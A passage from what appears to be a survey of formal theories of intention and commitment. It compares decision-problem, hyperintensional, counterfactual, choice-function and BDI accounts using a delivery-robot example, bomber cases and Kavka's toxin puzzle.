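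1. p holds in all its intention worlds, and
2. p is defined on its decision problem.

They leave open where the intention worlds come from. One option they describe is to take the most preferred of the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, which makes their theory almost the same as the simple definition with condition 2 added.

Carol's problem has four cells, given by whether she buys alcohol and whether she drinks. Buying corresponds to two of these cells, so she can intend it. The hangover, as the case is described, does not correspond to any set of cells, so she cannot intend it. The account also requires that if an act is defined on the problem, so is anything the agent believes to be a necessary means to it. Effects are treated differently on the grounds that attention is limited, and thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to succeed in drinking, while thinking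 about the hangover does not.

If the robot is considering only whether to deliver and which road to take, the state of its battery does not correspond to any set of cells, so the robot does not intend it. The same reasoning applies to the strategic bomber if he is deciding only whether to hit the factory.

Agents often do think about side effects, though. Beddor and Goldstein describe a reflective carouser who weighs the hangover before deciding to drink anyway. If her decision problem includes every act she considers, she counts as intending the hangover. They suggest building the problem only from acts that she believes will help cause what she wants all things considered. The problem then includes drinking but not the hangover. The test also excludes the civilians' deaths from the strategic bomber's problem but keeps them in the terror bomber's, because he believes they will help cause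 the demoralisation he wants. Beddor and Goldstein offer this only as one possible way to complete the theory.

Conjunctions pose a second difficulty. If the only cells are "p and q" and its negation, an agent can intend "p and q" without intending p. Ana could then intend to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix this winter without intending to ski at Chamonix. Beddor and Goldstein therefore require the decision problem to include the whole subject matter of a sentence. The subject matter of "p and q" includes whether p and whether q, so anyone who intends the conjunction also intends each half.

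### When equivalent descriptions differ

Suppose the robot's tyres wear down if and only if it makes a delivery. Within the worlds it believes possible, "the tyres wear" and "the robot delivers" hold in the same cells. If those are the relevant worlds, the robot intends the wear even though it has never considered its tyres. The same problem arises for Carol when she thinks she will have a hangover if and only if she drinks.

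Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, base their criticism on cases like these. A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50%. By agreeing to treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance. In another case, a citizen intends to pay her taxes, knowing that the monarch always spends them on ceremonies. Given the country's customs, "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go on ceremonies" are true in exactly the same worlds, yet she may intend only the first. Neither person is ignorant of anything relevant. Khaitovich and Özgün explain both cases by control. The citizen, for example, decides whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money.

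Beddor and Goldstein's first version treats all equivalent propositions alike. The version with subject matters distinguishes some of them, but it still doesn't distinguish two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds. The subject matter of a simple sentence is the division of worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false, so both sentences have the same subject matter.

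Khaitovich and Özgün also object to treating decision problems as divisions of worlds. In their example, a railway clerk has 48 tickets, one for each hourly train from each of two platforms. A customer asks for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over the ticket for that train but has no intention about the platform or the hour. But if each ticket is a cell, "a train at 13:00" covers two cells and "a train from platform 2" covers 24, so the clerk counts as intending both. This example is less persuasive than the taxpayer example, because a clerk who reads the hour off the ticket might well agree that he meant to sell a ticket for a 13:00 train.

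Their own logic treats decision problems as basic objects with no worlds inside them. It has three components:

- P is a non-empty set of decision problems.
- ⊕ combines problems. Problem a is part of problem b, written a ≤ b, when a ⊕ b = b.
- s assigns to each simple sentence p the set of problems that bringing about p would at least partly solve. If s(p) contains a problem, it also contains every larger problem of which that one is a part.

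The function s extends to complex sentences as follows:

s(¬φ) = s(φ)
s(φ ∨ ψ) = s(φ) ∩ s(ψ)
s(φ ∧ ψ) = {a ⊕ b : a ∈ s(φ), b ∈ s(ψ)}

At each world w the agent has a set R(w) of worlds in which its intentions succeed and a problem f(w) that it is trying to solve. It intends φ at w if and only if

R(w) ⊆ ‖φ‖ and f(w) ∈ s(φ).

To separate the robot's delivery from its tyre wear, let a be the problem of what to do with the parcel and b the problem of how to look after the tyres. Delivery belongs to a and to the combined problem a ⊕ b, while wear belongs to b and to a ⊕ b. If the robot is working on a, it intends the delivery and not the wear, even though the two are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün use a model of this form to prove that intention is hyperintensional, meaning that an agent can intend one proposition without intending another that is necessarily equivalent to it.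 In their logic, an agent still intends the necessary consequences of what it intends when those consequences also help to solve its problem. Intentions also remain consistent and still combine.

The logic classifies the two bombers correctly if we give the strategic bomber the problem of cutting supplies and the terror bomber the problem of demoralising the enemy, and if the deaths help to solve only the second problem. But the modeller chooses the values of the function s, and no rule in the logic puts necessary means into the agent's problem. Khaitovich and Özgün's examples also rely mainly on control, and they leave a formal account of it for later research.

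All these theories take the object of an intention to be a proposition. A speaker at the 2026 Australasian Association of Philosophy conference disputed this, arguing that someone who settles what to do is in a state whose content is like a command. If so, a theory of intention shouldn't begin by sorting worlds into those where the content is true and those where it is false.

### Fixing the outcome and asking whether the act still pays

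In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use the part of the ordering that the simple definition ignores. They ask whether an agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. The strategic bomber would stay at home if the factory were going to be destroyed without him, but he would still have a reason to bomb it if the civilians were going to die regardless.

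To make this exact, they describe a world by variables, such as whether the factory is destroyed, and by equations that state which variables affect which. The agent has probabilities for how things stand and utilities for whole worlds. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of act a, and let REF(a) be the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare a. For a set of outcome variables O′, let EU(a′ | O′ as under a) be the expected utility of doing a′ while the variables in O′ take the values they would have had under a. The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

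EU(a) ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of EU(a′ | O′ as under a)

and, for every proper subset O* of O′,

EU(a) > max over a′ in REF(a) of EU(a′ | O* as under a).

The first condition requires that some alternative be at least as good as a once the outcomes in O′ are guaranteed. The second requires that no alternative be at least as good as a when only some of those outcomes are guaranteed.

The following numbers are illustrative. Both bombers dislike killing equally, and flying has the same negative value for each of them. Their alternative is to stay at home, which is worth 0. The civilians' deaths cause the demoralisation.

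| | Strategic bomber | Terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Factory destroyed | 10 | 0 |
| Enemy demoralised | 0 | 10 |
| Civilians die | −4 | −4 |
| Flying the mission | −1 | −1 |
| Total for bombing | 5 | 5 |
| Staying home, factory destroyed anyway | 10 | 0 |
| Staying home, civilians die anyway | −4 | 6 |

For the strategic bomber, staying home is at least as good as bombing if the factory's destruction is guaranteed (10 against 5), but not if only the deaths are guaranteed (−4 against 5), so he intends the destruction but not the deaths. For the terror bomber, guaranteed deaths would demoralise the enemy without a flight, so staying home would be worth 10 − 4 = 6. He therefore intends the deaths, although he dislikes them as much as the strategic bomber does.

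The larger set O′ matters when an agent has two aims. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If we ignore the risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 to him. If only one of the deaths were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 50, so he would still plant the bomb. Doing nothing is as good as planting the bomb only if both deaths are guaranteed. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains both deaths, so he intends both.

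When an act has several possible outcomes, the agent intends the best possible value of the variable it is trying to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung may kill the patient, but she intends to cure the patient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" is a better word than "intends" if the chance of success is low.

For the robot, we compare w1, worth 6, with recharging first and then delivering by the free road, worth 5. If the parcel were on time despite the charging stop, the second plan would be worth 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, more than w1, so the robot intends the parcel to be on time. If the battery stayed uncharged despite the stop, the second plan would be worth only 5 + 1 − 4 = 2, less than w1, so the robot does not intend the uncharged battery. It also does not intend the tyre wear, which has no effect on utility. Skipping the stop is part of the act itself, and a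 separate definition covers acts. An agent intends an act if it had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. This definition correctly implies that the robot intends to skip the stop.

### How the model affects the answer

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's results depend on the modeller's choices, starting with the reference set. In one example, a philanthropist named Daniel values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, so it is worth 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, so it is worth 6. Daniel picks programme 1, and one would expect him to intend both the schools and the clinics. But if the 5 schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than programme 1's 8, so the schools alone are a sufficient set and he does not intend the clinics. If the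 only alternative in the reference set is to do nothing, that alternative is worth 5 with the schools guaranteed and 4 with the clinics guaranteed. It matches programme 1 only if both are guaranteed, so he intends both.

The authors defend this flexibility by suggesting that the reference set should contain the default act and whatever acts society considers appropriate. Peet (2023) builds the comparison into intention itself. His view, which he calls contrastivism, is that intention relates an agent, an act and an alternative. In side-effect cases, it can sound wrong to say that someone intends to do a thing but right to say that she intends to do it rather than something else. For example, the robot might be said to intend to leave its battery uncharged rather than arrive late.

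The choice of variables can also change which outcomes count as intended. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, someone who diverts the trolley does not intend the man's death, since she would have diverted it even if he had survived. In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main line and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has one variable for the hit and another for his death, she intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a variable only for his death, and treats his death as what stops the trolley, she intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second model when the agent cannot imagine the man surviving the collision.

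The definition can fail for the terror bomber in the same way. Suppose news reports demoralise the enemy, and in the model the blast causes the reports directly instead of through the deaths. Guaranteed deaths would then demoralise nobody, staying home would be worth −4, and by the definition he would no longer intend the deaths.

The definition can even miss an agent's main aim. Suppose a student studies, which lowers her utility by 1, to get good grades, which are worth 10 to her and will get her a job, also worth 10. Guaranteed grades would bring the job with them, so the grades are sufficient by themselves, and under the definition she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner restore this intention by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from the grades and assigning the grades' value to it. But her intention to get a job does not seem to depend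 on whether someone has listed that feeling separately.

### Equally good worlds

If only w1 is unavailable, w2 and w3 tie, and the robot intends to deliver but intends neither to recharge nor to use the toll road. Ties generally leave an agent with fewer intentions, because fewer propositions are true in every chosen world when more worlds are chosen. A coarser ordering creates more ties and so removes some side effects from what the agent intends.

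An agent can sometimes act on a disjunction for a while. Khaitovich and Özgün describe a traveller who can get to the railway station equally well by bus or tram. Both leave from the same stop, so she can walk there before choosing. The robot's two plans have no first step in common, because one begins at the charger and the other on the toll road. Like Buridan's ass, it has to pick one before it can start.

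Suppose the robot picks w2 and sets off for the charger. The worlds are still tied, so C(S) contains both, and on the simple definition the robot has no intention to recharge even though it is on its way to do so. One response is to let the choice function return a single world by some arbitrary rule, such as taking the first on the list. That supplies the missing intention, but the rule is not a preference. If w3 had been worth 5.01, the robot would have taken it, whereas an agent that really preferred w2 might not have.

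The other response is to record the agent's choice as a separate fact about the agent, as Souza and colleagues do with adopted plans. Rao and Georgeff face the same problem in their logic, where an agent with several intended actions open to it cannot act intentionally until it has chosen one. They suggest treating deliberation as a further action or letting the agent choose arbitrarily.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's two conditions give a strange result for ties. If the robot picks w2 and the reference set contains the plan for w3, that plan is already as good as the robot's choice, even if we guarantee no outcomes. The empty set of outcomes meets the first condition, so no larger set can meet the second, and the robot intends no outcome, not even the delivery. If we instead compare the choice with staying at the depot, the robot does intend the delivery, because staying would be worth 6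 if someone else delivered the parcel.

### Kavka's toxin

Worlds can differ in what the agent intends as well as in what it does, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka used this in a 1983 puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He pays in the morning, before you would drink it, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

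Suppose the money is worth 10 and the illness −1. Then intending to drink and drinking is worth 9, intending to drink and not drinking is worth 10, neither intending nor drinking is worth 0, and drinking without having intended to is worth −1. If all four worlds are options at midnight, the best is the one where you intend to drink and then don't. But if you choose only that world, you intend not to drink on the simple definition, because you don't drink in any world you chose. In the chosen world, however, you intend to drink. You therefore cannot bring that world about by choosing it, and it has to be removed from the options.

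The best remaining world is the one worth 9, in which you intend to drink and then do. But by the afternoon you will have the money, and not drinking will be better by 1. If you foresee this at midnight, you do not believe you can reach the world worth 9 either. That leaves only the world in which you form no intention to drink and go without the money. Kavka likewise concluded that you cannot intend to drink just because the intention pays, if you will have no reason to drink when the time comes.

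The simple definition therefore gives his answer, provided that the menu reflects what the agent expects to choose later. Someone who could trust herself to carry out her decision would still have the world worth 9 on her menu, so she would choose it and intend to drink.

Logics of intention differ on whether they can express the toxin puzzle. Khaitovich and Özgün exclude intentions about intentions from their formal language. Rao and Georgeff allow them, and in their logic an agent that intends to form an intention to act must believe there is a possible future in which it believes it will act. Someone who is sure she will always expect not to drink the toxin does not meet this condition.

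### A learned policy with no model of the world

Unlike the agents in the cases so far, a model-free reinforcement-learning agent does not represent possible worlds. It learns a policy by trial and error from a reward signal, and after training it looks up the action for its current situation. It does not predict what that action will lead to, so it has no set of worlds to rank or choose among.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such an agent can still have intentions. They compare it to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, the fast, effortless thinking behind most everyday behaviour, as opposed to the slow reasoning of System 2. People do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating, so intention cannot require planning.

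They then turn to the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, which says that someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They argue that an agent can be said to want X if its reward function rewards X. If an act led to X more often than its alternatives during training, the agent became more likely to perform it. They hold that this training history can stand in for both the belief and acting because of it.

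Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the main objection, which is that an agent unable to predict the results of its acts hardly has beliefs about them. They turn instead to another of Duff's tests, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its act a failure without that effect. Many learning agents have a value function, which estimates the reward to expect from each situation. A result that falls well short of the estimate could count as a disappointment, and so indicate what the agent was aiming at. But a value function ranks situations rather than worlds, and many different worlds can follow from a single situation.

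Another objection comes from criminal law, where people who act in their sleep can plead automatism. If a model-free agent is more like a sleepwalker than a person acting from habit, it does not act intentionally. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this possibility without ruling it out. The analogy with habit is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that learned its policy by trial and error never consciously formed a relevant intention. Markus Schlosser, the philosopher they rely on, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the agent consciously formed such an intention, at the time or earlier.

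Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that an observer needs a causal model of the agent's training environment to tell which of a policy's effects are aims, means or side effects. They suggest that a recommender system trained to maximise engagement might intend to change its users' preferences, if changing them is a necessary means. The system itself cannot do the analysis that would settle whether it does. They therefore consider it possible that a model-free agent has intentions only when taken together with its training environment. This is a considerable concession, because the law and ordinary speech both treat intention as a state of the agent.

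The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and acting intentionally. A model-free policy might qualify as acting intentionally, but the case that it intends to do something in the future is much weaker, because it stores no decision about what to do later. If the robot had learned its route by trial and error and the free road had never closed during training, nothing in its policy would ensure that it switched to the toll road when the free road did close.

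## When an intention should survive a change of options

A robot that ranks worlds can respond when a road closes or reopens, but it should not reconsider every decision it has made. If it always chooses by the same ranking, many of its intentions survive the loss of an option. Choosing consistently does not ensure that they survive when a better option appears or the ranking changes.

### Two conditions on choice

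Amartya Sen formulated two conditions that connect an agent's choices from larger and smaller menus. Let T be a menu and S a smaller menu contained in it.

- α (alpha): if x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S, then x ∈ C(S).
- β (beta): if x and y are both in C(S), then C(T) contains both of them or neither.

The robot would violate α if it accepted w1, the best option, from the full menu but switched to w3 on learning that w8, the worst, was unavailable. Losing w8 gives it no reason to stop accepting w1. It would violate β if it accepted both w2 and w3 when they were the only options, but accepted only w3 once w5 was added.

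If there are finitely many worlds and C applies to every non-empty menu of them, then C satisfies α and β exactly when a complete and transitive ordering rationalises it. Such an ordering ensures α because a world that is best in T is also best in any smaller menu that contains it. It ensures β because two worlds that tie for best in S stay tied in T, so any world ranked above one is also ranked above the other.

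For the other direction, we build the ordering from choices between pairs, letting x ≽ y when x ∈ C({x, y}). This ordering is complete because C always returns something. The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. Every member of C(S) is best in S. If x ∈ C(S), then α gives x ∈ C({x, y}) for each y in S, so x ≽ y.
2. Every best member of S is in C(S). Let x be best and let z be any member of C(S). By α, z ∈ C({x, z}), and x is in C({x, z}) because x ≽ z. Since z ∈ C(S), β puts x in C(S) too.
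3. The ordering is transitive. Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider C({x, y, z}). If it contains z, then α and β applied to the pair y, z show that it contains y. If it contains y, the same argument for x and y shows that it contains x. It therefore contains x in every case, and α gives x ≽ z.

Behaviourists think an ordering only summarises a pattern of choices. On their view, the theorem gives the exact conditions under which such a summary is possible. A robot that ran on a long list of habits would still choose as if it ranked worlds, provided its habits satisfied α and β.

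### Losing options without losing intentions

Suppose the menu shrinks from S to S′ and at least one chosen world, x, is still on it. Then, under the simple definition, the agent still intends everything it intended before.

To prove this, let z be any world the agent chooses from S′. By α, it also chooses x from S′. Since it chooses both x and z from S′, and chooses x from S, β implies that it chose z from S as well. Therefore

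C(S′) ⊆ C(S)

and any proposition true throughout C(S) is true throughout C(S′).

α ensures that the agent still accepts the chosen worlds that remain available, and β prevents it from accepting worlds that it rejected before. Without β, a newly accepted world might lack something that all the old ones had in common, and the agent would lose an intention.

The agent may also gain intentions. With w1 missing, the robot's chosen worlds are w2 and w3. If the toll road then closes, only w2 remains. The robot still intends to deliver, and it now also intends to recharge and to avoid the toll road.

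The guarantee no longer holds when none of the chosen worlds remains available. When the robot loses w1, its only chosen world on the full menu, it still intends to deliver but no longer intends to avoid the toll road or to skip recharging. It intends to deliver as long as w1, w2 or w3 is available, because each is worth at least 5 and the best world without a delivery is worth 4.

If all three disappear, w4 and w5 tie at 4. The robot recharges in both, so it intends to recharge, the opposite of what it intended at the start. It no longer intends to deliver, because it makes no delivery in w5. The robot has been consistent throughout, and its intentions changed because different worlds became top-ranked.

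### Agents who cannot compare everything

An agent may be unable to settle on one ordering. Suppose the robot cannot decide whether delivery is worth 5 and recharging 3, as in the original table, or the other way round. The second ordering makes w5 the best world, with utility 6, while w1 falls to 4 and w2 stays at 5.

De Bock and de Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability*, show how to choose with a set of orderings. The agent accepts an option if at least one ordering ranks nothing on the menu strictly above it, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that a choice function can be represented this way exactly when it satisfies their coherence axioms, one of which is α. Their options form a vector space, as bets with numerical payoffs do, and their orderings must respect addition and scaling. The same rule also works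 for a finite list of worlds.

The robot accepts w1 and w5 from the full menu. It rejects w2, the compromise in which it both delivers and recharges, because w1 is better under one ordering and w5 is better under the other. A single partial ordering that kept only the comparisons the two orderings agree on would leave w2 unbeaten. The set of orderings holds more information because it can represent the judgement that some option on the menu is better than w2 without specifying which one.

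Since the robot accepts w1 and w5, it intends to avoid the toll road and to do exactly one of delivering and recharging. If w1 disappears, the original ordering ranks w2 and w3 highest and the other still ranks w5 highest, so the robot accepts all three. It loses both intentions even though w5, one of the worlds it had chosen, is still available. The choice function violates β, because the robot accepts both w3 and w5 from the smaller menu but only w5 from the larger one. Approximate orderings can violate β in a similar way.

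A weaker guarantee remains. The economist Charles Plott proposed a condition called path independence, which allows an agent to divide a menu into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the winners:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

A choice function built from a set of complete and transitive orderings satisfies it, because a world that tops the whole menu under some ordering also tops its own part under that ordering. Path independence also allows us to replace just one part of a menu by its chosen members. If every chosen world survives when the menu shrinks from S to S′, then

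C(S) = C(S ∪ S′) = C(C(S) ∪ S′) = C(S′)

and the agent's intentions stay exactly as they were. An agent that satisfies both α and β needs only one surviving chosen world to keep its intentions. An agent that is merely path independent may need all of them.

### Better options and changed rankings

Under α, a world the agent rejected cannot become acceptable merely because another world has joined the menu. However, the new world itself may displace the old choice. Suppose the free road is closed and the robot is halfway along the toll road, heading for w3, when the free road reopens. If the robot simply consults the table again, it finds w1 back on the menu at 6, one better than w3, and abandons its plan. It would abandon the plan even if the improvement were only 0.01.

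The robot can lose an intention even when a new option is only equally good. If w3 is the only best world and a repaired charger then makes the equally good w2 available, the robot chooses both. It therefore no longer intends to use the toll road, although it may already be driving along it.

Changes in the ranking cause more trouble, because α and β compare choices made by the same choice function and do not apply when the function changes. If recharging is worth c instead of 3, w1 is still worth 6 and w2 is worth c + 2, so w2 is better when c is above 4. If estimates of the next shift's workload move c back and forth between 3.9 and 4.1, the robot keeps turning towards the charger and then away from it. It may never arrive anywhere, even though each choice is correct by the ranking at the time.

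An intention normally resists changes like these, and a theory of commitment has to describe this resistance without making it absolute.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, whose logic starts from a set of chosen worlds with no ordering, build the resistance into their definition of a persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it meets three conditions:

1. In all its chosen worlds, p is true at some later time.
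2. It believes that p is false now.
3. It will not give up the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An intention to act is then a persistent goal to have done the act after believing that one was about to do it. This excludes doing the act by accident. A relativised version of the persistent goal gives the agent another reason to drop the goal. If the robot's goal of delivering the parcel is relative to the customer's wanting it, the robot may drop the goal on learning that the customer has cancelled.

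Finding a better road is not one of these reasons for dropping a persistent goal. If delivering by the toll road is such a goal, the robot keeps it when the free road reopens.

Oddly, though, this definition makes whether the robot has a persistent goal this morning depend on what it does this afternoon. If it is going to drop the delivery at three o'clock for no reason, it fails the third condition now, so by definition it never intended to deliver. Ordinarily we would say that it had the intention and then abandoned it without good reason.

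### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff add commitment to their logic as an axiom about how an agent's intentions, such as the intention that p will inevitably come about, change over time. This lets them describe agents with different degrees of commitment.

- A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes p.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes p or no longer believes that p is possible.
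- An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes p or no longer has the possibility of p as a goal.

The axioms specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not when it must. The following results are for a robot that intends to deliver by the toll road.

| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has delivered by the toll road | may drop | may drop | may drop |
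| The toll road is permanently closed | keeps | may drop | may drop |
| The customer has cancelled, so delivery is no longer a goal | keeps | keeps | may drop |
| The free road has reopened, but delivery by the toll road is still a goal | keeps | keeps | keeps |

The open-minded robot may give up when the road closes because, in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent must believe that its goals are achievable. They also describe a mixed agent, which is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It may change its goal, but it sticks to its chosen means as long as it believes they are still possible.

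They add an axiom against infinite deferral to these strategies, which requires an agent to give up every intention eventually. A blindly committed agent that intends p will therefore come to believe p at some point, because blind commitment allows only futures in which the agent comes to believe p or intends it forever, and the axiom rules out intending it forever. The same holds for a single-minded agent if it keeps believing p is possible until it believes p is true, and for an open-minded agent if it keeps p as a goal until then. If the agent's beliefs are also always true, it actually achieves p.

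These results are weaker than they look, as Rao and Georgeff point out. The proofs never use the axiom that an agent acts on its intentions, so the conclusion would hold even if the agent did nothing intentionally. Also, the extra conditions on single-minded and open-minded agents are facts about the future that the agent cannot control.

They therefore prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intentional actions and keeps its beliefs about p while performing them. Such an agent will come to believe that it has achieved p. Because it can work this out, it knows that success depends on continuing to act. This avoids the Little Nell problem, in which an agent concludes that its plan will succeed, infers that the problem is solved, and so drops the plan.

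### Whether the ordering can explain commitment

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether commitment needs anything beyond beliefs and a ranking. On one view, an agent persists because of what it would lose by changing course, which can be calculated without mentioning intention. Suppose the time and battery charge needed to turn round on the toll road would reduce the value of the robot's delivery by k. Delivering by the reopened free road is then worth 6 − k, and the robot should continue along the toll road if k is above 1.

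This view is attractive because the ranked worlds are complete. Each world includes its own history, so the ranking can count wasted fuel, a broken promise or a colleague left waiting. The view also explains when persistence is sensible. Unlike a blindly committed robot, which keeps going whatever it gives up, a robot that counts the losses from switching turns round when the gain is large enough.

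Those who side with Bratman can reply with a case in which the robot has made a decision but not yet acted on it. The robot is still at the depot, w2 and w3 tie, and it settles on w2 without moving or telling anyone. It now has a reason to book a slot at the charger that it lacked before, although the ordering of the two worlds has not changed. A defender of the ordering could rank worlds lower when the robot departs from its decision, but the ordering would then depend partly on the decision we wanted it to explain.

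Another proposal treats a decision as a constraint. Once the robot settles on w2, it strikes out every world that does not fit the plan and chooses from what remains. The persistence result then applies, because the chosen world is still on the smaller menu. But a menu contains the worlds the agent believes it can bring about, and the toll road is as open as before. If the robot strikes out w3 only because it has settled on w2, then its settled state explains the smaller menu, and that state is what Bratman calls an intention. Likewise, if the robot believes it will not take the toll road, it believes this because it has made up its mind.

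A better answer for the defender is to add a desire not to reopen settled questions. This requires no new kind of attitude, since desires can arise from events, and making a decision may be one of them. But Bratman distinguishes influencing conduct from controlling it, and an ordinary desire only influences it. It competes with all the others, so the desire to take a slightly better road might outweigh the desire not to reconsider. If the desire not to reconsider almost always prevails, and the robot also plans around it and refuses to adopt anything incompatible with it, then it has every role that Bratman gives to an intention, and the dispute is mostly about what to call it.

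The remaining design difference is that a robot with switching costs must compare its options to find out that it should persist, while a robot with a stored intention can persist without comparing them. This matters when the comparison takes a lot of time or computation.

Switching costs can also make any act of persistence optimal, however foolish, if we are free to assume they are large enough. They explain persistence only if something other than the persistence itself determines their size, as the length of the road determines the time needed to turn round.

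### Revising intentions by value and cost

The most direct attempt to combine separate intentions with a ranking comes from Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*. An agent in their model has beliefs, desires and a set I of intentions, each of which pairs an action with the result it should achieve. A function v gives a value to every set of desires, and a function c gives a cost to sets of actions. The value of a set need not be the sum of the values of its members, and the same is true of costs. The benefit of I is

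ben(I) = v(desires that I would satisfy) − c(actions in I).

A rational agent meets five conditions. Its beliefs are consistent, it believes it can carry out each intended action, its intended results are consistent with one another, it does not already believe that any of those results holds, and no other set of intentions that meets the first four conditions has a higher benefit.

Their example is an agent in Paris who wants to visit a colleague in London, avoid being hungry, and have a good meal. Reaching London is worth 1,000 by itself, and satisfying all three desires is worth 1,100. The agent can take a taxi to the airport and arrive early enough for a good meal there, or take the cheaper bus. It chooses the taxi. The colleague then promises dinner at a fine restaurant, so reaching London now includes a good meal.

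| Plan | Cost | Benefit before the invitation | Benefit after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, meal at the airport, flight | 590 | 510 | 510 |
| Bus, takeaway food, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
| Eat at home, bus, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
| Bus, flight | 520 | 480 | 540 |

The agent gives up the taxi, and two plans now tie for the highest benefit. Grant and colleagues add a rule of parsimony for such cases. Among the tied sets of intentions, the agent chooses one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible and, if that leaves a tie, one with the fewest intentions overall. Here both plans keep only the flight from the old intentions and contain three intentions in total, so the agent may adopt either.

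Parsimony solves the robot's problem with ties. If the robot has adopted w2 and nothing changes, it keeps w2, because switching to w3 would discard intentions for no gain. But if the value of w3 rises from 5 to 5.01, the robot must switch, because commitment in this model only breaks ties.

This fits poorly with Grant and colleagues' reason for parsimony. They argue that an agent is more predictable if it changes its intentions as little as possible, so others have less need to coordinate with it again. If predictability is valuable, it should sometimes outweigh a small gain in benefit, but under their rule it never can. They describe their account as lying between the continual optimisation of decision theory and the view that agents reconsider only occasionally.

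The model ties intentions closely to the ranking, even when they come from someone else's order. Under the weakest kind of order, the agent adopts an intention only if doing so does not reduce the benefit. After choosing takeaway food, he can switch to eating at home when his wife asks, because the benefit is still 560. Stronger orders change whatever would have prevented him from adopting the intention. When his wife tells him to buy a present at the airport, he comes to believe that he can. When his boss tells him to take the taxi, its cost in his calculation falls from 50 to 0.

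When the boss tells the agent to telephone a customer to set up a meeting, the agent acquires a desire for the meeting with a value of 1,100, as much as all his other desires together. Grant and colleagues concede that any number would do if it made the new intention rational. An employee might well make the call while caring no more about the meeting than before, but the model cannot represent such an employee, because an intention that the ranking does not support is irrational by definition.

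### Counting the steps already taken

In Grant and colleagues' model, an intention has no parts. The agent has either adopted "take the taxi" or not, and the model can't represent an intention that is partly carried out. In the doctoral thesis *GROVE*, Leask objects that such an agent cannot make progress, revise part of a plan, or notice that carrying out one intention interferes with another. The model also assumes that actions never fail.

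GROVE replaces sets of intentions with whole courses of action. Each goal comes with a tree of plans and subgoals, and each way through the tree gives a sequence of steps. The agent interleaves the sequences for its various goals, keeping only combinations in which no step destroys the conditions that a later step needs. A preference relation, which may be partial, ranks the results. The agent also records the steps it has taken. To decide what to do next, it looks for a continuation σ such that

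h′ followed by σ is one of the interleavings,

where h′ is the history of its steps, possibly with the steps towards some goals left out. It may follow σ if no other available continuation is preferable and σ does not pursue goals that it already believes achieved. It takes one step, updates its beliefs and goals, and works out the continuations again.

Leask illustrates the idea with a cafeteria robot that has orders for a coffee and a tea. It has just picked up a cup when one customer cancels the coffee. An agent that started from scratch would put the cup down and pick it up again. The GROVE agent keeps the cup and makes the tea, because picking up a cup is also the first step of that task.

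Here, an agent keeps its intention when the progress it has made leaves that intention the better option. Suppose our delivery robot wants to arrive as soon as possible, and the toll road takes 20 minutes while the free road takes 15. The free road is closed when the robot leaves the depot, so it takes the toll road. If the free road reopens after one minute, turning back and using it takes 16 minutes, compared with the 19 that remain on the toll road, so the robot turns back. If it reopens after ten minutes, turning back takes 25 minutes while carrying on takes 10, so the robot carries on. The agent's preference concerns only the steps still to come, so past effort matters only if it reduces the work that remains.

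GROVE therefore supports the view that much apparent commitment is a ranking applied from the agent's current position. But it gives no weight to a decision the agent hasn't acted on. If the robot has settled on the toll road but not yet moved, its history contains no relevant step, and it switches as soon as the free road reopens. Ties are also a problem, because the agent may follow any of the equally good continuations and recomputes them after every step. It could set off for the charger and then turn towards the toll road, unless its preferences count the wasted step against switching.

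Leask also accepts that a rational agent should sometimes abandon an intention on which it has made progress for a preferable alternative that is incompatible with it. This departs from single-minded commitment, which lasts as long as the agent believes its aim is possible. It is less clear how far GROVE meets Grant and colleagues' conditions. Leask claims in the body of the thesis that it meets all five, but in the abstract claims only weak rationality, which omits optimality.

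### Intentions with dates

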